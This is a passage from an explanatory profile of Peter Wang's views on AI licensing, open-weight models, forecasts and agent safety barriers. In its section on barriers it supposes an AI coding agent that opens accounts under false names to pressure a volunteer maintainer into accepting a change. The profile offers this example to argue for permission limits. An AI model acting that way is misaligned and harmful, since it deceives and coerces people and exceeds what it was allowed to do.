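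Bluesky made its own proposal in March 2025. Users could allow or refuse four kinds of reuse, which Fediverse Report lists as generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving and "protocol bridging" (carrying posts over to other social networks). The setting would apply to the whole account. If a user chose nothing, it would stay "undefined", and whoever wanted the data would have to decide whether to use it.

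This covers only the first part of Wang's idea, because it lets people state a preference but has no payment terms and no duties that pass to a model. The developer who writes as ngerakines compares it to robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary. He also argues that the categories are too broad, since someone might let an AI system look up their posts to answer a question but refuse to let it train on them.

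Even this modest plan alarmed some users, who saw it as a retreat from Bluesky's promise not to train AI on their posts, according to Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' When Scraping Data for AI Training*. The company was not proposing to train AI models itself, but *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that the outcome could be much the same, with somebody else profiting from a model built on users' posts.

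The proposal seems to have stalled inside Bluesky by the spring of 2026, though outside developers were still discussing it. bnewbold's *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo* connects the proposal to draft standards for AI preferences from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. It is unclear whether Wang had any part in Bluesky's version.

### Where AMPL stands

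By the end of 2024 Wang had discussed the idea with lawyers, staff of the US patent office and people who train models at leading AI companies. He planned workshops for early 2025 to produce a first draft. That February he still described the licence as a work in progress, and he does not appear to have published its text since.

He has also presented the broader idea at Harvard Law School with Chandler Vaughn, who had become Anaconda's chief product officer in January 2024. The listing for the school's *New Legal Directions for a Global AI Commons* describes Vaughn as Wang's "company cofounder". Vaughn is not otherwise known as a founder of Anaconda, so this may refer to another company or be a mistake.

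A group called AI Commons has published a draft licence with the same initials, the "AI Model Public License" (*AMPL*), which is at version 0.9. Creators can add up to four modules to its permissive base licence. One requires any model trained on the data to carry the same licence, and another calls for commercial users above a revenue threshold to pay into a shared pool.

No link can be shown between this licence and the one Wang described, although they are similar and the title of his Harvard talk suggests a connection. The group's pages mention neither Wang nor Anaconda, and AI Commons' *Silence is not a license. Permissions must be explicit* traces the licence to work that began in 2018, about five years before Wang says he started. The name may be a coincidence, or the two projects may have influenced each other in ways that neither Wang nor the group has described.

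The modules of the AI Commons draft licence are still being written. The group says the legal text demonstrates a shared vocabulary for permissions, and that it isn't asking others to adopt the text as a licence.

OpenMDW is further along, but it solves a different problem. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* presents it as a ready-made licence for releasing models, along with any data and code published with them. Users must keep the licence text and credit notices, and they lose their rights if they start a patent lawsuit over the material. Otherwise they can do what they like with the model and its outputs. OpenMDW would be much simpler than AMPL for a laboratory that wants others to build on its model, but it would not give an essayist a share of a company's revenue.

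## His views on AI risk, open models and public understanding

Wang thinks AI may be about as important as fire and writing. He told High Signal in February 2025 that he had said this a few months earlier to a group of policy and legal people in Washington, because he found them complacent. He told them that some work that used to require a human brain, and so a person who needed food, clothing and housing, could now be done with chips and electricity. He allowed that this might be hype but thought it was close to the truth.

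He rejects both of the conclusions people usually draw from this. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Wang later mocked the idea of handing that much to the head of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He was equally tired of "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, and of calls to shut the data centres down.

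His view had not softened a year later, when he told Rutt that he found it depressing how simple the arguments for and against AI had become. The Jim Rutt Show (2026) published the interview, *Peter Wang on the Metaphysics of Quality, Sucker's Bets, and Ofness*, in May 2026.

### Eighty lines of code

Wang attended the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. Afterwards, he complained that politicians were treating AI as the next Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He had held up his phone to show people a screenshot of about 80 lines of Python, which he thought came from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for explaining how language models work.

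The code was the core of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. A step called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In "Maria made tea because she was cold", this lets the model connect "she" with "Maria". More arithmetic follows, and the model repeats the process through many layers before giving a probability for every possible next token. Each layer uses the same few operations, mostly multiplying grids of numbers, so they take very little NumPy code.

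Wang argued that a nuclear bomb needs rare material and enormous plants such as Hanford in Washington State. He described Hanford as enriching uranium, but it made plutonium. A language model, he said, needs a lot of text, perhaps a slightly bigger supercomputer than a university has, and about a hundred lines of code. He concluded that a country with €100 billion to spend might do better to teach its people what AI is and how to use it. He also worried that comparing AI to a doomsday weapon would scare the public into boycotting it.

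This is a good argument against treating the basic method as a state secret, but a poor one about safety, because the 80 lines only specify how to do the arithmetic. How a model responds to a request depends on its weights, and even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million of them. Nobody could tell from the code whether a model would write a computer virus or refuse, because the same code might do either with different weights.

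If Wang is right that the ingredients for AI are common, control also becomes harder. Inspectors can look for nuclear programmes partly because few places can enrich uranium. AI inspectors would have no such bottleneck to watch if anyone with as much computing power as a university could train a dangerous model.

### How his forecasts have held up

Wang's Paris argument rested on several forecasts. He expected models to become smaller and cheaper to run, with a hundredfold improvement still possible. He also expected the largest models to become nearly identical, so that owning one would give no company a lasting advantage. Organisations would stand out through their own data instead. Anaconda would benefit if these forecasts proved right, because it sells tools for running models on customers' own computers.

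Wang's forecast about lasting advantage had the best evidence. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched the full version of o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Wang already knew of DeepSeek's work when he spoke, so the comparison supports his reasoning more than it tests his forecast.

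Public test scores leave out anything companies have not released, and a lead of a few months may be worth a lot to a company that can afford to keep renewing it. Still, R1 showed that a rival could catch up with a leading model quite soon, which is most of what Wang claimed.

Wang took his reason for expecting models to become alike from a 2024 paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. He explained the idea on The Jim Rutt Show that December. A model that recognises only cats has little in common with one that recognises only aeroplanes, but general models have to cover almost everything people write about, so they tend to organise it in similar ways. A small model may have a rough concept of a dog, and a larger one may add breeds to much the same concept.

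Similar test scores don't settle this, because two models can get the same score in different ways. Even if their internal concepts are very similar, they may behave differently, and behaviour matters more for safety.

The forecast about size is partly right. Rutt had just tried Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion weights, which could run on a large PC. It did as well as GPT-4o, then a leading model, on his three coding projects, but when he asked it about himself, it invented books and speeches. Wang thought small models were already good enough for many jobs, and that the main use of the giant ones might be to make data and tests for improving the small ones.

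Some of his evidence was muddled. He said developers could "quantize" models from hundreds of billions of weights to a few billion and keep 85 to 90% of the performance, but quantizing a model keeps all the weights and stores each one less precisely. It shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. To get fewer weights, developers usually train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation.

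The big technology companies have not acted as if they would soon need fewer chips. In early 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $300 billion or more that year, much of it on data centres. This doesn't prove him wrong, because data centres also run models for customers, and cheaper models may attract more customers. But it suggests that the leading companies think they need much more computing power than a slightly larger university supercomputer would provide.

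The hundredfold improvement is too vague to test, since Wang gave neither a measure nor a date.

### The dangers he accepts

Wang is most worried about automated systems that act faster than people can follow. He calls them "cybernetic", a word from the early study of control systems. For example, a gun on a rolling battleship needs a machine that senses the movement, predicts the next roll, adjusts the aim and checks the result. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Wang used the word for software that runs this whole loop without a human.

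One of his examples was a report that Libyan forces had sent explosive drones into a marked area to hit any vehicle that matched a description. Another was the flash crash, a sudden fall in prices that happens when trading programs react to one another in unintended ways. Wang knew a little about trading from his consulting days.

Wang gave Rutt a gentler example, the F-16 fighter, which is unstable in the air and needs constant correction by a flight computer. The pilot moves the stick, but the computer determines how the control surfaces move. Engineers call this "fly-by-wire", and Wang thinks the name is a comforting fiction because it suggests that the pilot is directly in control. He expects information systems to put many more people in the pilot's position, and says some companies will profit by pretending otherwise. He admitted that this brought him close to the doomers' concerns.

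For Wang, though, the worst harm may be gradual. He told Fridman that everyone can see a nuclear explosion and understand that it is bad, but social media cut people off from one another too slowly for them to notice. A teenager whose friends are all on an app can't easily leave it. Each person chooses, but the company that runs the app shapes what the whole group does. This may be another reason he dislikes the comparison with the bomb, which draws attention to a single spectacular disaster.

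He sits on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. Rutt mentioned this when introducing him in 2026, and the center's *Team and Board* lists him as one of seven board members, alongside co-founder Tristan Harris.

Wang also objects to how few people get the credit and the power. Coding models learned from programs and answers that huge numbers of people had published for free. But at the US presidential inauguration and in Paris, he saw politicians honouring the heads of companies. He compared the unpaid contributors to tenant farmers. He also told Fridman that financial markets have become too complex for most people, so those closest to them explain them to everyone else and use their position to get rich. He expected the same to happen with AI.

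### Barriers around AI agents

Wang models his practical remedy on factory safety. An industrial robot arm can't detect people nearby, and it can kill anyone within reach when the power comes on. Factories still use these robots, but they put a stop button at a safe distance, mark the floor with tape and sometimes build a cage around the arm.

He suggested similar barriers for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. Before running a program that an agent wrote to tidy up a company's sales records, for example, the user could see a list of the files it would read or change and the network connections it would open. If it queried a database, a separate program could check that it used only the tables the user had named. Wang also thought agents might assemble programs from well-known pieces, which software could check automatically, instead of writing arbitrary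 code. The user would set the task and check the plan, and the agent would work out the details.

Some harms would be hard to stop this way. Suppose a company asks an agent to get a change accepted into a public software project, and the volunteer who runs the project rejects it. The agent could open several accounts under false names and use them to pressure the volunteer into accepting it.

This agent would be dangerous because it could manipulate people, whereas a robot arm is dangerous because it doesn't notice them. A list of network connections might not help much either, because posting on a public project's site is normal for a coding agent.

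Wang could reply that the company gave this agent too much freedom. An agent that can't open accounts or post messages without permission can't pester anybody, however bad its judgement is.

That is a fair defence of barriers for an agent that only tidies sales records, but it is weaker for many other products, because people want agents that can send email, publish code and buy things. Someone has to judge what those actions mean as well as which sites the agent visits. Wang would give that job to a human, but a person who approves hundreds of actions a day is in much the same position as his fighter pilot.

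The factory comparison also leaves out a second safeguard, training. A developer can train a model to refuse some harmful requests, but not reliably enough to do without the barriers.

### Why he wants organisations to run their own models

Wang's main argument for open-weight models is that a serious business has to be able to explain its decisions later. For example, a regulator might ask a bank whether the model it used to assess loan applications five years ago treated women unfairly. If the model ran on another company's servers, that company has probably changed it many times since, often to block newly discovered ways of getting round its safeguards. But if the bank kept its own copy of the weights, it can run the old applications again and study the results.

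Wang doesn't base his case for open models on privacy, because a business can already pay Microsoft for a private copy of an OpenAI model. He also thinks having the weights isn't enough. Most open-weight models come without their training data, a gap he hopes AMPL will help close. Techstrong TV's *The Debate Over OpenAI* (2025) lists unclear data sources and dependence on proprietary systems among the topics of an interview he gave that May.

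Publishing a model's weights has a drawback, which Wang's factory comparison illustrates. A robot's owner decides whether to put a cage around it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them without the barriers Wang recommends, and nobody can recall the copies. This matters more as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones in capability.

### Open source as cooperation between strangers

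Wang used to think of open source mainly as a kind of licence and a programming community. By 2025 he was more interested in it as a way for people who had never met to make something valuable without competing over it.

His favourite example is the group behind NumPy, SciPy and the other basic Python packages for science. He told Fridman that about a dozen people had done the essential work, and that their software now produced billions of dollars of value a day. That figure was a guess, and he did not say how he would measure it. Even $1 billion a day would be $365 billion a year. His smaller claim, that no hedge fund could have known in advance which twelve people to hire, is more convincing.

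Fridman objected that most of these people had jobs, and that the ordinary economy had paid for the free time in which they wrote the software. Wang agreed that somebody has to produce the surplus. He thought rich societies already had enough surplus to support much more of this work, if people bought fewer things they didn't need.

In *The Open Source Cybernetic Revolution*, a 2022 episode of the Vanishing Gradients podcast, Wang discussed open source as a model for how civilisation might develop. The episode's reading list on Chartable includes Elinor Ostrom, the economist who studied how communities look after shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation without handing them to the state or a private owner. He later discussed on the Win-Win Podcast whether open software, science and AI could help solve the world's coordination problems or might make everything worse.

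Software is easier to share than a fishery because a million people can copy NumPy and leave just as much for everyone else. Maintainers are scarce, though, which is why Anaconda's payments to open-source projects matter to Wang. AI falls somewhere in between, because anyone can copy finished weights, but the chips and electricity are limited. A dozen volunteers could write NumPy in their evenings, but for a leading model they would need a company like DeepSeek to pay for the training and then give the result away.

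### How people make sense of it together

Public education is Wang's most consistent recommendation. He told Rutt in 2024 that the right thing was to make as many people as possible aware of what was happening. He suggests that people at work spend a couple of days a week trying models of different sizes. He bases this on Cynefin, a decision-making framework that advises people in a complex situation to try something small, see what happens and then respond. Anaconda has a chat channel about AI news that is open to staff in every department.

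But he doesn't think individual learning is enough. He is interested in "sensemaking", meaning how a group forms a shared picture of events. He told Fridman that people either leave this to large, ageing institutions or try to do it alone online. He would prefer groups of between half and five times Dunbar's number, a rough estimate of how many stable relationships a person can keep up. That number is usually put at 150, so the groups would have about 75 to 750 people. Fridman thought better technology could make them much larger. Wang doubted that it could increase the number more than about tenfold, because trust takes time and attention.

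In the 2026 interview he added that a group's joint attention is scarce. When an emergency alert sounds on every phone in a city, people learn about the danger and also know that everyone else has heard, which makes it easier to act together. If the same people read different news feeds, each may be well informed and still not know what their neighbours know. Wang blames social media for much of this, and says people can't repair it while they believe those in charge are preying on them.

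He also said that AI could change people collectively much more than it changes any individual, so he disliked hearing Americans talk about it as a powerful tool they must keep from China. He compared this to a liver and a pancreas fighting over who should run the body.

The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a country can gain from an AI system that harms its rival, whereas organs share a body and die with it. Earlier in the conversation, Wang had agreed with Rutt that whenever people cooperate, someone is tempted to cheat. A tribe can shame or expel a cheat, but Wang did not say who would do that to the United States or China.
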